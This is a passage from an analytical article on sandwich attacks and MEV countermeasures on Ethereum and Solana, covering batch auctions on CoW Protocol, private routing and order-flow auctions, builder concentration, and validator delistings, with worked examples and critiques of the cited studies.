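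A displaced share can't be meaningfully calculated here either, because Flashbots set out to reduce congestion, while the harm that continued was victims' losses. Failed bids from searchers who used bundles disappeared from the chain, but the wider benefit is disputed. Weintraub and colleagues observed a steep fall in gas prices in April 2021 and suggested that ordinary users no longer had to bid against bots, but prices rose again from September. Piet and colleagues cite earlier work that found no significant reduction in network congestion. In Capponi and colleagues' model, a private pool raises the minimum fee because it attracts trades that people would otherwise have held back.

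The danger of miners rewriting the chain also remained. In 12 days of data, Piet and colleagues found four blocks with enough MEV that a large miner could profit by replacing them and taking it, but no sign that anyone had done so.

Sandwiches became safer to attempt, and Weintraub and colleagues concluded that Flashbots had increased the total number of MEV transactions. Some of that increase would probably have come anyway as trading on Ethereum grew. The critics they quote blamed the design, with one calling this kind of system "a poorly designed tax on users" and others calling it theft.

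The closest thing to evasion was the 13.2% of sandwiches that went through other private channels. Flashbots published every bundle that reached the chain, but the operators of rival pools such as Eden and Taichi did not disclose which transactions they had carried, so a searcher who disliked publicity had a reason to prefer those pools. Weintraub and colleagues couldn't tell whether searchers chose them for that reason, and lower fees or a private deal with a miner would explain the choice equally well.

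They also considered a proposal that would actually have stopped anyone from choosing the order of transactions, by having Ethereum shuffle each block at random. They put an attacker's chance of getting the right order at 25%, but it is one in six, since three transactions can fall in six equally likely orders. Either way, they expected searchers to respond by sending many copies of each trade in the hope that one landed in the right place, which would have brought back the congestion that Flashbots was trying to end.

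## 2020 to 2026: batch auctions and the extraction they leave

A batch auction collects orders over a short period and settles them together at one price, the uniform clearing price. A trade's position in the batch therefore doesn't matter, unlike with random shuffling, which still puts some trades ahead of others.

Suppose a batch auction settles the sandwich from the earlier worked example. The pool again holds 1,000 ETH and 3,000,000 USDC. The attacker buys ETH with 15,000 USDC, the victim buys ETH with 30,000 USDC, and the attacker sells whatever ETH it bought. The attacker's two orders cancel out, so only the victim's 30,000 USDC goes to the pool. The pool pays 9.90 ETH for it, which sets the price at 3,030 USDC per ETH.

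| Order | Price one after another | Price in a batch |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker buys | 3,015 | 3,030 |
| Victim buys | 3,060 | 3,030 |
| Attacker sells | 3,075 | 3,030 |

The attacker gets back exactly the 15,000 USDC it spent, and the victim receives as much ETH as it would have without the attack. The three orders can run in six sequences, and in a batch all six give this result.

The idea of batch auctions comes from work on stock exchanges. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed frequent batch auctions because continuous trading rewards whoever reacts first. If all orders from the same interval count as simultaneous, traders have to compete on price instead of speed. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) says that blockchain researchers "rediscovered" this proposal, but Canidio and Fritsch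 credit it in *Arbitrageurs’ profits, LVR, and sandwich attacks* (2023).

### One auction on CoW Protocol

The software company Gnosis launched a batch-auction exchange on Ethereum in 2020. Its successor is CoW Protocol, named after the "coincidence of wants" between users who want opposite trades. An auction there runs as follows:

1. A user signs an order stating the tokens, the amount and the worst acceptable price. The order is only a message, so it doesn't enter the mempool.
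2. CoW shows the open orders to solvers, firms that compete to fill them. A solver can match users with each other, trade through AMMs or sell from its own stock of tokens.
3. Solvers bid on single orders or on groups. As CoW Protocol's *Fair Combinatorial Batch Auction* explains, CoW discards any group bid that would give an order less than another solver offers it separately.
4. CoW scores the remaining bids by adding the users' surplus to the fees CoW earns. Surplus is how much better a user does than the worst price they would accept. The combination of bids with the highest total score wins.
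5. Each winning solver settles its trades on the blockchain before a deadline.

Under CoW Protocol's current price rule, everyone trading the same two tokens in the same direction gets the same price, apart from an allowance for orders that trigger extra code. Buyers and sellers may get slightly different prices, but an order's position in the batch still has no value.

CoW pays each winning solver roughly what it added to the auction, which is the total score minus the score the other solvers would have reached without it. UniswapX, a service from Uniswap's developers, has no such reward. Its users also sign the outcome they want, but competing traders called fillers quote a price for each order separately, and the winner keeps whatever it earns beyond that price. The filler has to deliver the agreed amount, which protects the user from a sandwich, but two users trading at the same moment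 may get different prices.

### A pool built for batches

A common price doesn't fully protect a batch that trades with an ordinary pool. Suppose the attacker puts only its purchase into the batch. The pool receives 45,000 USDC and pays 14.78 ETH, so both buyers pay 3,045 USDC per ETH. This raises the pool's price to 3,091. If the attacker is first to sell its 4.93 ETH there, it receives 15,149 USDC. Its gain of 149 USDC is half what the full sandwich earned, and it comes out of the victim's trade.

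The attacker gains because an ordinary AMM charges less for a purchase, on average, than its price after that purchase. Canidio and Fritsch, who both worked for CoW, designed an AMM without this gap. If a pool holds X ETH and Y USDC and a batch buys x ETH, the price per ETH is:

- ordinary pool: Y / (X − x)
- batch pool: Y / (X − 2x)

The second formula sets the price for the whole batch equal to the pool's price after the batch. The same 45,000 USDC buys 14.56 ETH at 3,090, which is also the pool's new price, so the attacker can't profit by selling straight back.

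The victim would pay more at 3,090, so Canidio and Fritsch rely on other traders to correct the price. If ETH costs 3,000 on a large outside exchange, arbitrageurs can buy it there and sell it into the batch. As long as the batch price is above 3,000, another arbitrageur can profit by selling more, so the price falls to 3,000, or close to it if fees make small differences unprofitable. Canidio and Fritsch prove that in this equilibrium arbitrageurs make no profit at the pool's expense and nobody can sandwich a trade by moving the pool's price.

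The proof assumes many competing arbitrageurs with plenty of money, and an outside market so large that trades in the pool don't affect the outside price. Arbitrageurs must also be able to see the batch and join it. Nobody may trade with the pool except through the batch, since a buyer could otherwise split one purchase into many small ones and get almost the ordinary pool's price.

The operator who assembles the batch could break the second-to-last assumption by shutting out rival arbitrageurs. Canidio and Fritsch calculate that the operator would then take exactly half of what arbitrageurs take from an ordinary pool. If ETH rose from 3,000 to 3,300, arbitrageurs would earn about 7,150 USDC from the ordinary pool in the example, and a dishonest operator would earn about 3,570 from the batch version. Users could see the operator's trades on the blockchain afterwards and punish it.

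*Notes on the LVR of FM-AMM* later modeled arbitrage losses and found them smaller only under some combinations of price volatility, transaction costs and pool size. The claim that arbitrage profit disappears entirely is therefore less well supported than the claim that position in a batch is worthless, which follows from the fact alone that all trades in a batch get the same price.

### What the price rule leaves open

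A uniform price makes all orderings of a batch equivalent, but someone still chooses which orders enter it.

Zhang, Li and colleagues show in *Computation of Optimal MEV in Decentralized Exchanges* how a block builder could exploit that choice. Suppose tokens A, B and C are each worth a dollar. One user offers 2 A for at least 1 B, another offers 1 B for at least 4 C, and a third offers 4 C for at least 2 A. The three orders match exactly. But the builder can leave out the second user and insert an identical order of its own, turning 1 B into 4 C for a $3 profit without changing any price in the batch.

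The builder in this model has no competitors. On CoW, a rival solver could win by giving part of the $3 to the two remaining users, so the harm depends on how hard solvers compete. Finding the most profitable attack is NP-hard in general, meaning no known method solves every case efficiently. This gives users only limited protection, because an attacker can use any profitable attack, and the most profitable one is quick to find when all orders trade against a single token such as USDC.

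A settlement that trades through an ordinary AMM can be sandwiched. CoW Protocol's *Solver rewards* says that if the trades bring in less than the solver promised, the solver owes the difference in a weekly accounting. The solver therefore bears the loss first, but solvers that expect such losses will offer users less. Canidio and Fritsch write that when a batch also uses an ordinary pool, arbitrageurs can still backrun the batch's trades there, at the expense of the pool's liquidity providers, who supply its tokens.

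Enforcement is also weaker than the term "guarantee" suggests. Under CoW Protocol's *Solver competition rules*, the smart contract enforces only the rule that no order may trade below its limit price. CoW's own servers enforce the uniform price. Token holders enforce a third group of rules by vote, including bans on shifting surplus between users and on inflating bids. This group also requires solvers to match the prices available on major AMMs, though *Towards formalizing EBBO rules*, a post on CoW's forum, acknowledged that not all settlements had done so. A solver that fails to match those prices has 72 hours to reimburse the user before CoW excludes it and moves to confiscate its deposit. CoW also fines solvers that win an order and don't settle it. On Ethereum the fine is at most 0.01% of the order's value for most token pairs, and never more than $20 per order.

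### How many solvers compete

If only a few solvers compete, they could agree to bid less. *CIP-Draft*, a proposal posted on CoW's forum in 2025, described how a cartel might hold a private auction and submit only the winner's bid to CoW. With no second bid for comparison, the winner would appear to have contributed everything and would collect the maximum reward each time. A forum member posting as AndreaC replied that a newcomer could undercut the cartel as long as joining the competition was easy. Neither post offered evidence that a cartel existed.

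Zhang (2026), in *Incentives and Market Structure in Intent-Based Exchanges*, measured market concentration over 395 days up to March 30, 2026. About 22 solvers were active on Ethereum at a time, but the largest one's share of volume rose from 30% to 40% after CoW changed its rewards in December 2025. Concentration fell for orders below $10,000 and rose for larger ones, with the largest increase for those above $100,000. UniswapX became even more concentrated. By the end of December, its fillers were about as concentrated as a market of two equal-sized firms, compared with four for CoW's solvers.

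In the nearly four months after the change, a solver called Rizzolver settled about 11,260 trades of more than $100,000 each, together worth at least $3.5 billion. Rizzolver handled a little under 40% of CoW's volume, so CoW's total volume was probably at least $9 billion, or more than $2 billion a month. Canidio and Fritsch had put it at just over $1 billion a month in January 2024.

Zhang found no change in the average price users received, though the test could have missed a change smaller than about 0.07%. The extra concentration may therefore have cost users up to about $70 on a $100,000 order.

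### Solvers adapt to their pay

Until December 2025, CoW paid a winning solver at most 0.012 ETH per auction. Suppose a solver could give users 0.060 ETH of surplus and its closest rival could give 0.042. If the solver bid the full 0.060, it would beat its rival by 0.018 but be paid only 0.012. If it bid 0.054, it would still win and be paid 0.012, and it could also keep the remaining 0.006. The solver can't see its rival's bid, so bidding low risks losing the auction. *Combinatorial Auctions*, another post on the forum, estimated that the cap mattered in about 9% of auctions.

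CoW's records show that another reward was gamed and repaired several times. Users need a quote before signing an order, and CoW decided to pay solvers for providing quotes. The proposal, reproduced on the governance-vote site Goverland, set aside 20% of a weekly budget of 383,307 COW (CoW's own token), or about 76,700 COW a week.

Solvers then collected rewards for optimistic quotes, and in many cases didn't try to fill the orders. Users got a worse price than the quote, a delay or no trade. On the rollup Base, bots trading the same tokens back and forth also drove up the payments, according to CIP-72, the proposal that addressed both problems. By April 2025 CoW's staff were removing some bots from the weekly calculation by hand.

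Token holders unanimously approved CIP-72 in a vote that the data site DefiLlama dates to August 1 to 8, 2025. From mid-August, a quote earned a reward only if the solver later executed the order at least as well as it had quoted. In December, CIP-74 introduced a fee of about 0.02% on trades, partly to discourage bots that swapped near-identical tokens. *CIP-74 Retrospective* reported lower volume on Arbitrum and Base and attributed part of the drop to the intended loss of those bots. In 2026, CoW replaced the flat payment per quote with a budget of about 10% of its revenue, which it divides among the five most accurate quotes for each order.

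CIP-74 also replaced the 0.012 ETH cap with one tied to the fees CoW earned from each solver's trades. That made large orders more attractive and left little reward for small ones. According to *CIP-85*, the solver that filled the most small orders earned 3.3 ETH from them between December 2, 2025 and February 24, 2026, but would have earned 25.3 ETH under the proposed rule.

The new rule revived "consistency rewards", an older payment for taking part regularly. CoW had abandoned the original version partly because it was based on the number of valid solutions each solver submitted, which solvers could easily manipulate. The 2026 version counted how many completed orders a solver had bid on. According to the proposal itself, solvers might manipulate this count too, by submitting bids they didn't intend to carry out or by trading with themselves. On June 30, 2026, CoW replaced the count with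 a score that multiplies the quality of a solver's bids by the share of its winning orders that it settles on time.

AndreaC had predicted as much in the 2025 debate: "Realistically, solvers will always try to game any mechanism to maximize payoffs."

### A rule for every ordering

*Closing the first precondition*, a 2026 post on the Ethereum research forum, argues that most countermeasures against MEV only move extraction, because someone still controls the order of trades, whereas a uniform price makes that control worthless. The post's author is building a batch exchange and acknowledges that it hasn't yet faced attackers at scale, but the worked example supports the argument. Unlike a ban on sandwiches, a uniform price doesn't rely on a definition that searchers could work around, because every ordering within the batch pays the same.

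CoW's experience fits this distinction. Its reward rules dealt with one observed behaviour at a time, and CoW had to keep revising them. The price rule has changed much less. The problems CoW reported with solvers concern the prices they offer and how they earn rewards, not the order of trades within a batch. This is what the nearest-unblocked-strategy claim predicts when a rule covers part of a system completely.

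The reward gaming, though, was a new way for solvers to make money rather than displaced sandwich profit, because the payments for quotes came from CoW's own budget, whether or not anyone had previously sandwiched the same users. Leaving out a user's order and taking its place is a better candidate for displacement, since that profit does come from users' trades. Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that this is possible but don't measure how often it happens.

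The price rule also protects only the orders that enter a batch. Other traders kept sending swaps straight to ordinary pools, where sandwiches still worked, so searchers didn't need a way around the rule.

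## 2021 to 2025: private submission and the sale of backrunning rights

A trader who wants to keep using ordinary pools can hide the trade instead of batching it. This usually means changing one wallet setting, the RPC endpoint (the internet address where the wallet sends signed transactions), to a private endpoint run by Flashbots Protect, MEV Blocker or a similar service.

### What a private route hides, and from whom

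Bots watching the public mempool can't see a private trade until its block appears, and the validator can't read it before signing the block. But the company running the endpoint and every builder that receives the trade can read it in full, and any of them could sandwich it or leak it to someone who would. Heimbach and colleagues list the builders as the trusted party on a plain private route. If the route includes an order-flow auction (OFA), the user also has to trust the auction's operator and the searchers who bid in it.

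Builders have a commercial reason not to exploit the trades that private submission services send them. Vinyas and Janicot (2025) point out in *Private MEV Protection RPCs* that a builder might lose the competition to produce blocks if a service cuts it off.

Private submission also delays backruns. Searchers can't see a private trade in time to follow it in the same block, so they have to wait for the next block. According to Yüksel's *A Retrospective Analysis of Public and Private Order Flow*, order flow auctions (OFAs) arose from the demand for these delayed backruns.

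### One trade through an auction

In the earlier worked example, a trader bought ETH with 30,000 USDC and left behind a backrun worth 297 USDC before fees. An OFA would handle the same purchase like this:

1. The trader's wallet sends the signed transaction to the auction's operator.
2. The operator shows searchers some or all of the details.
3. A searcher bids 250 USDC and submits a bundle with the trader's purchase first and its own sale second.
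4. The operator rejects any bundle that would worsen the trader's price and sends the best of the others to builders.
5. A builder puts the bundle in its block. Vinyas and Janicot give a typical split of the bid as 90% to the user and 10% to the builder, which here means 225 and 25 USDC.
6. To win the block auction, the builder passes on part of its share to the validator, say 20 USDC.

The searcher keeps 47 USDC, the trader gets a rebate of 225, the validator gets 20 and the builder gets 5. The rebate returns about three-quarters of what the trader lost by pushing up the pool's price. A sandwich would have cost the trader about 299 USDC. On a private route without an auction, the trader would have avoided the sandwich but received no rebate. If no searcher bids, the purchase goes ahead as an ordinary private transaction.

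Order flow auctions (OFAs) are designed to allow backruns, so growth in backruns isn't by itself evidence of evasion. Some of the additional backruns may be ones that would have happened in the same block as the trade if private routes hadn't delayed them. Searchers would be evading the countermeasure if they used information revealed by the auction to frontrun the trade, and some appear to have done so.

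### How much the searchers see

A searcher needs to know a trade's pool, direction and size to price a backrun. A sandwich attacker needs the same information, so each service has to choose what to reveal and to whom.

| | MEV-Share | MEV Blocker | Blink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can bid | Anyone | Anyone, or a selected group | Approved searchers |
| What they see | Hints chosen by the user | The trade without its signature or slippage tolerance, mixed with fakes | The full transaction |
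| Main protection | Missing details | Risk of attacking a fake | Vetting of searchers |

MEV-Share is the auction behind Flashbots Protect. Its users can reveal anything from a few details to the whole transaction. It also hashes each transaction's identifier a second time so searchers can't simply look it up.

MEV Blocker, which CoW Protocol helps run, mixes fake trades in with the real ones it sends out. If an attacker buys 15,000 USDC of ETH ahead of a fake trade, no purchase follows to raise the price, and the attacker loses about 90 USDC in pool fees (0.3% each on buying and selling). A successful sandwich in the worked example would earn about 209 USDC after the same fees, so attacking every trade would lose money on average only if fakes outnumbered real trades by more than about 2.3 to one. Hiding the slippage tolerance adds another risk, because the victim's trade fails if the attacker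 buys too much.

MEV Blocker discards any bundle built around a fake trade. For real trades, it restores the user's signature before sending the bundle to builders. Searchers never receive the signature, so they can't submit the trade themselves to avoid paying the rebate.

Blink relies on choosing its searchers well, since an approved searcher has everything it needs to plan a sandwich attack. Vinyas and Janicot complained that neither Blink nor Merkle, a service with the same design, disclosed its selection criteria. The two services merged in 2026.

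### A benchmark from one of the competitors

Vinyas and Janicot tested all four services between December 6, 2024 and January 16, 2025. Both worked for CoW DAO, the organisation behind CoW Protocol, so they were comparing their own product with its rivals. They sent identical copies of 273 transactions through the services at the same time, of which 120 were swaps and most of the rest were simple transfers.

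| | MEV Blocker | Flashbots | Blink | Merkle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait (blocks) | 1.34 | 1.49 | 1.56 | 1.86 |
| Average price compared with MEV Blocker | – | 0.21% worse | 0.09% worse | 0.09% worse |
| Average backrun value (ETH) | 0.00350 | 0.00088 | 0.00173 | 0.00108 |
| Average rebate to user (ETH) | 0.00350 | 0.00088 | 0 | 0 |

The price differences are weak evidence because none was significant at the 5% level. Also, whichever of a swap's four copies landed first moved the pool's price against the other three, so a faster service would tend to get a better price even if it did nothing else differently.

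The zeros for Blink and Merkle may only mean that the study's transactions carried no API key, a registered access code. Both services paid refunds only to senders with a key and otherwise kept the money, and the study doesn't make clear whether it used one. Its results are also inconsistent in places. In the text, three services have success rates above 90% and Merkle has 74%, but the closing table gives 84% or 85% for the three and 70% for Merkle. That table also lists Flashbots' average rebate as 0.0016 ETH, nearly double the earlier figure.

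The benchmark is more useful for showing how a service's fees affect its users. Blink and Merkle charged builders 90% of each transaction's priority fee, the tip a user pays for faster inclusion. A builder would keep only 11 gwei of a 110-gwei tip, so it would earn more by including a Flashbots transaction that offered 75 gwei. MEV Blocker instead charged builders a fixed amount for each block they won, so they had no reason to put its users' transactions last.

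Most swaps produced no backrun. The 43 trades between ETH and USDC produced none, because those pools were deep enough to absorb them without opening a price gap large enough to exploit. In each comparison with MEV Blocker, at most 30 of the 120 swaps had a backrun on either service. Private routes therefore benefited most trades mainly by protecting them from frontrunning, and only occasionally through a rebate.

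### Victims move to private routes

In *Sandwiched and Silent*, Mancino and Rezzoli (2025) used data from November 2024 to February 2025 to follow 36,205 addresses after they were first recorded being sandwiched in the public mempool. Within 60 days, 13,473 of them (37.2%) had sent their first private transaction. The proportion was higher after each further attack and passed 54% by the seventh.

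Mancino and Rezzoli interpret this as learning, but their data fit other explanations too. Addresses that were sandwiched more often also made more transactions overall, so they had more chances to try a private route for any reason. Traders who switched to private routes had lost almost the same amounts as those who didn't. Many victims transacted again on the day of the attack, which suggests they hadn't noticed it. The study also has no comparison group of similar traders who weren't attacked.

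Such a group would matter because private routing was spreading anyway. The private share of Ethereum transactions rose from 31.8% in November 2024 to 50.1% in February 2025, and nearly all of the increase came in the last month. Between January and February, the number of private transactions grew by 4.6 million. To account for that growth, each of the 13,473 switchers would have had to send more than 340 extra transactions. Wallets and trading apps that changed their default route are a likelier cause, though Mancino and Rezzoli didn't test this.

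### Builders that get trades their rivals don't

Some searchers and trading apps send their transactions to only one builder, an arrangement called exclusive order flow. They may want to keep a strategy secret, get an exact position in the block or receive a refund when they overpay. The builder gains because it can offer validators a more valuable block than its rivals can.

In *The Centralizing Effects of Private Order Flow on Proposer-Builder Separation*, Gupta, Pai and Resnick (2023) use a model of two builders to show that selling private trades can enlarge a builder's small advantage. Suppose builder A can earn 10 from arbitrage between Ethereum and a centralized exchange, and builder B can earn 8. A user's trade is worth another 5 to whichever builder includes it.

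If both builders have the trade, their blocks are worth 15 and 13. A wins the block auction by paying the validator 13 and keeps 2.

Now suppose the trade is sold to one builder before the block auction. If A buys it, A's block is worth 15 against B's 8, a lead of 7. If B buys it, B's block is worth 13 against A's 10, a lead of 3. B will therefore pay at most 3 for the trade, so A outbids B and gets it for 3. A then wins the block for 8 and keeps 4, twice as much as before. The seller of the trade gains 3, and the validator receives 5 less.

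In a second version of the model, the builders bid for the trade before they know what their arbitrage will be worth. Builder A, whose arbitrage is worth even slightly more on average, still always buys the trade. If the two builders are almost equal, the trade is worth as much as an average arbitrage, and arbitrage values are exponentially distributed, buying the trade raises A's chance of winning the block from about 50% to 82%.

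Gupta and colleagues used blocks from April 2023 to check the assumption that some builders are better at arbitrage. In their fitted model, three builders rumoured to have ties to high-frequency trading firms had a 31% chance of winning a block when ETH's price on the exchange Binance had been flat for the previous 12 seconds. The chance rose steeply with the size of the price move.

The model fits exclusive deals better than it fits the auctions above, which sell only the backrun and usually offer the user's trade to several builders. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that such sharing weakens the effect. Flashbots Protect was a partial exception at the time of the benchmark because, according to Vinyas and Janicot, it showed trades to Flashbots' own builder first.

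Zhang and colleagues measured how exclusive each stream of transactions was by comparing each builder's share of the stream's fees with that builder's overall market share. Between September 2023 and August 2025, 75 exclusive streams supplied 71% of builders' revenue from trading. The two leading builders, Titan and beaverbuild, gained market share as their exclusive revenue grew, but later kept their positions even when that revenue fluctuated. Zhang and colleagues conclude that exclusive deals sped up concentration but weren't its root cause, since large builders attract more transactions by winning more blocks.

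No builder had more than 20% of the market in late 2022. By September 2024, Titan and beaverbuild together had 87.7%. Beaverbuild later joined BuilderNet, a group of operators that share transactions inside secure hardware. In an undated snapshot of Rated's *PBS Landscape* from after that change, Titan had 50.6% of blocks, BuilderNet had 29.9% and Quasar, a newer builder, had 15.5%.

Builder surplus, the amount left after a builder pays the validator, is more concentrated than block production. Rosenmayr and Samadi (2026) estimate in *The State of Ethereum Block Building since 2024, Part II* that Titan receives 80–85% of it. Some of this later goes back to searchers and apps as refunds, so Titan's profit is smaller. Rosenmayr and Samadi's firm, Greenfield, has invested in Titan's parent company and in CoW Protocol.

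A builder can earn fees from a private trade without worsening the user's price, so this concentration isn't displaced sandwich profit. But it leaves users who hide their trades dependent on a few firms.

### How jaredfromsubway.eth kept going

The largest sandwich operator on Ethereum, jaredfromsubway.eth, started its bot on February 27, 2023. According to CoinMarketCap's *EigenPhi*, the bot took in over $40.6 million in less than three months and made $6.3 million in profit. EigenPhi produced these figures, and a source quoted in The Block's *Jaredfromsubway.eth's MEV bot rakes in millions of dollars in three months* warned that it usually overestimates revenue. At its height that spring, the bot had transactions in more than 60% of Ethereum's blocks.

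It then had fewer public trades to target. By March 2026, 85% of trades on Ethereum's decentralized exchanges and 95% of their volume used private routes, according to *When Frontrunning is Alchemy*, a post on Flashbots' forum. The average public trade was therefore less than a third the size of the average private one.

The operator continued its sandwich attacks but changed its methods. Flashbots' *The State of Sandwich Attacks* notes that the operator's second contract relies more on other people's trades to help move the price. This makes the attacks look less like the standard pattern of one purchase, one victim and one sale, and detection tools appear to miss more of them. It is unclear whether the operator wanted to avoid detection or just needed less of its own money to move prices.

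Rosenmayr and Samadi found that the sandwich bot first sent its bundles only to beaverbuild. After beaverbuild moved to BuilderNet in 2025, the bot began sending them to all the large builders, roughly in proportion to their market shares. A rival sandwich bot gives all its profits to one small builder, bobTheBuilder, whose operators may also run that bot.

The evidence that jaredfromsubway followed its victims onto private routes is weaker. Mancino and Rezzoli linked it to about 65% of the frontruns against private trades that they found in November and December 2024. But they caution that their archive may have missed some public broadcasts, which would make some public trades look private. Torpey (2026), in *Infamous Front-Running Crypto Bot 'Jaredfromsubway' Gets Tricked and Drained for $7.5M*, cites an estimate that the bot carried out about 70% of all Ethereum sandwiches in the year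 from November 2024. A bot with that share would also account for most of the frontruns against any public trades mislabelled as private.

These changes fit the nearest-unblocked-strategy claim in one respect, because the operator stayed close to its old strategy as conditions worsened. But the better-documented changes helped it compete for the trades that were still public and didn't get around the protection on the rest.

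The remaining sandwich attacks earned little. EigenPhi's dashboard listed $4.75 million in profit for all sandwich bots over 30 days in early 2026, but *When Frontrunning is Alchemy* traced about $4.70 million of that to three attacks with badly mispriced tokens. In one of them, the dashboard showed a profit of $1.79 million from a victim who had spent $1.44. Without these errors, the average attack earned less than a dollar.

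In June 2026, an attacker used fake trading opportunities to take about $7.5 million in genuine tokens from the jaredfromsubway bot. According to Torpey, the attacker spent weeks setting up 66 counterfeit tokens, with fake pools that looked profitable. To trade there, the bot gave the attacker's contracts permission to spend its tokens. The first trades used up each permission immediately, so they seemed harmless. Later trades left some permissions unused, and once enough had accumulated, the attacker used them to withdraw the bot's tokens. In figures Rosenmayr and Samadi published seven weeks later, jaredfromsubway was still paying more in priority fees than anyone else on Ethereum.

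## 2023 to 2026: Solana closes one source of leaks after another

Solana has no public mempool of its own, so in principle every trade there by default gets some of the protection that a private route gives on Ethereum. Searchers still sandwiched tens of thousands of Solana trades a day for most of the period from early 2024 to mid-2026, while the organisations around Solana closed one source of leaked trades after another.

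### How trades leaked from Jito's relay

Solana's validators know in advance whose turn it is to produce blocks. A producer gets four consecutive slots of about 400 milliseconds each, with at most one block per slot. When a user submits a trade, Solana's software forwards it directly to the next few producers. Nobody else can read the trade before it runs unless one of those producers, or the app or service that sent it, leaks it.

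Jito Labs, which develops widely used validator software, made some of these trades readable. Validators that opted in received their transactions through Jito's relay, which held each one for up to 200 milliseconds. During that delay, searchers who subscribed to the relay could read the trades and send bundles built around them, so the relay was in effect a public mempool for those validators.

Jito suspended its mempool function in March 2024. In a statement reproduced in CoinDesk's *Solana Client Developer Jito Ends 'Mempool' Function* (2024), the company said it had tried to reject sandwich bundles, but its solutions "became a cat-and-mouse game with MEV searchers". The nearest-unblocked-strategy claim predicts this outcome for a filter that blocks one pattern at a time.

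Later measures targeted validators. Holders of SOL, Solana's currency, can delegate it to a validator, which then produces more blocks and earns more. In June 2024 the Solana Foundation removed more than 30 operators from its delegation program, according to Unlock Blockchain. SolanaFloor's *Solana Foundation Defends Users Against Sandwich Attacks* quotes the Foundation as saying the operators were "participating in mempools which allow sandwich attacks". CoinGape's *Solana Takes Action Against Validators Involved in Sandwich Attacks* notes that the operators could still produce blocks, but without the Foundation's SOL. Marinade and JitoSOL, which pool holders' SOL and delegate it, delisted validators in February and October 2025.

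### Finding sandwiches in completed trades

Heimbach and colleagues searched six blockchains for sandwich attacks on protected trades between July 2023 and June 2026. They found 28.0 million on Solana, which earned attackers about $345 million after fees, and fewer than 75,000 on the other five combined.

A completed trade doesn't show who read it in advance, so they inferred attacks from three rules:

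1. **Structure.** A wallet trades in a pool and later reverses the trade. In between, another wallet trades in the first direction at a worse price. On Solana, the attack can span the turns of up to three producers, or about five seconds.
2. **Distinct roles.** A transaction can't be both a victim and part of an attack in the same sandwich.
3. **Persistence.** The wallet has to meet the thresholds described earlier for number of attacks, success rate and share of its swaps.

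The study's last rule, that sandwiches must make up at least a quarter of a wallet's swaps, affects the Solana total most. Raising the threshold to half would reduce the count to 18.0 million, and lowering it to a tenth would increase it to 34.9 million. Comparisons over time are more reliable than the total because the same rule applies throughout.

The study counts every trade caught between the attacker's two trades as a victim, although the attacker probably targeted only one. On Solana, 36% of sandwiches have more than one victim. Each of the 8,631 Solana "bots" is a wallet, so the data can't show whether the same people kept attacking after each intervention.

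### Five periods

A tight sandwich is three consecutive transactions in one block. The study treats a producer as over-represented if its share of attacks is more than 1.5 times its share of blocks.

| Start of period | Attacks per day | Share in slots of over-represented producers | Tight | Across blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023: Jito's mempool open | 9,000 | 50% | 54% | 39% |
| March 2024: Jito closes it | 28,000 | 7% | 87% | 13% |
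| June 2024: Solana Foundation delists validators | 46,000 | 16% | 84% | 15% |
| February 2025: Marinade delists validators | 26,000 | 9% | 18% | 79% |
| October 2025: JitoSOL delists validators | 20,000 | 2% | 1% | 96% |

Attacks became common only in October 2023 and peaked at 125,169 a day just before Jito closed its mempool. In the next period they averaged 78% below that peak. The average from before the closure includes months with hardly any attacks, so comparing the two averages misleadingly makes the closure look like a failure.

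Less than two weeks after the closure, *Solana overtakes Ethereum on DEX volume amid memecoin ‘presale’ frenzy* (Rowe, 2024) reported that weekly volume on Solana's exchanges had risen 67% to $21.3 billion, so a fall in trading doesn't explain the drop. Even if every attack at the peak had depended on Jito's mempool, the displaced share, measured in attacks rather than victims' losses, would be only about 0.22 for the following three months.

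Some of the access did come back, through private mempools that were a close substitute for Jito's. After the closure, Helius' *Solana MEV*, an introduction from a Solana infrastructure company, warned that someone might copy Jito's mempool, though this would be hard technically and socially. The company's later *Solana MEV Report* concluded that the closure had encouraged less transparent mempools for a select group of users. The Foundation's stated reason for its delistings agrees with this.

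### Attacks per dollar traded

Daily attacks rose by 64% after the Foundation's delistings, but trading was growing too. *State of Solana Q2 2024* (Horton, 2024) put average volume on Raydium, Solana's largest exchange that year, at $867 million a day in the second quarter, up 77% from the first. Those figures and the annual total in SolanaFloor's *Solana’s DEX Volume Hits Trillion Dollar Mark* together imply about $2.2 billion a day in the second half of 2024. Growth in trading could therefore account for the whole increase in attacks.

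Heimbach and colleagues didn't adjust their counts for volume. The table below makes a rough adjustment by spreading each period's attacks evenly over its days. The volumes for 2024 and 2025 come from SolanaFloor, and those for 2026 come from Blockworks Advisory's *Solana Tokenholder Report* (2026), which the Solana Foundation funded.

| | Attacks (millions) | Volume ($ billions) | Attacks per $1 million traded |
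|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 12–14 | 969 | 12–15 |
| 2025 | 10 | 1,950 | 5 |
| January–June 2026 | 3.7 | 449 | 8 |

Attacks per dollar traded fell by more than half between 2024 and 2025. The raw counts understate this improvement because volume doubled.

The delistings may not be the only reason the attack rate fell. Memecoins, tokens that people trade mostly on hype, attract traders whom Helius describes as especially susceptible to sandwiches. CryptoSlate's *Solana trading activity falls 44% in Q2* attributes a fall in Solana's revenue in spring 2025 to reduced memecoin speculation. Having fewer of these traders to target would also have lowered the attack rate.

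It is unclear whether the rate rose in 2026, since volume estimates differ between sources. Helius' *Solana Ecosystem Report H1 2025* gives more than $890 billion for the first five months of 2025, while the daily averages in CryptoSlate's article imply about $565 billion. If SolanaFloor's total for 2025 is too high by a similar proportion, the true rate that year was about 8, the same as in 2026.

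Trading also shifted toward proprietary market makers, professional firms that trade with their own money and update their prices several times a second. They handled 53% of volume in the second quarter of 2026, up from 30% a year earlier. Heimbach and colleagues' data don't include BisonFi, the largest of these firms. If we exclude such firms' volume, applying the 30% share to the whole 2025 period and the 53% share to the whole 2026 period, the rate becomes about 7 attacks per $1 million in 2025 and 18 in 2026. So attacks on ordinary pools may have become more frequent again relative to trading, even as the daily count fell.

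### From one block to several

In an attack across blocks, the attacker sends the purchase and the sale separately instead of in one bundle, and the two can land in different producers' slots. The attacker still has to learn of the victim's trade early or guess it, but no longer needs a producer to guarantee the order of the transactions.

The loss of control makes the attack less reliable. Over the three years, 44.6% of Solana sandwiches had at least one extra trade in the same pool between the attacker's two trades, and 12% made no profit even before fees.

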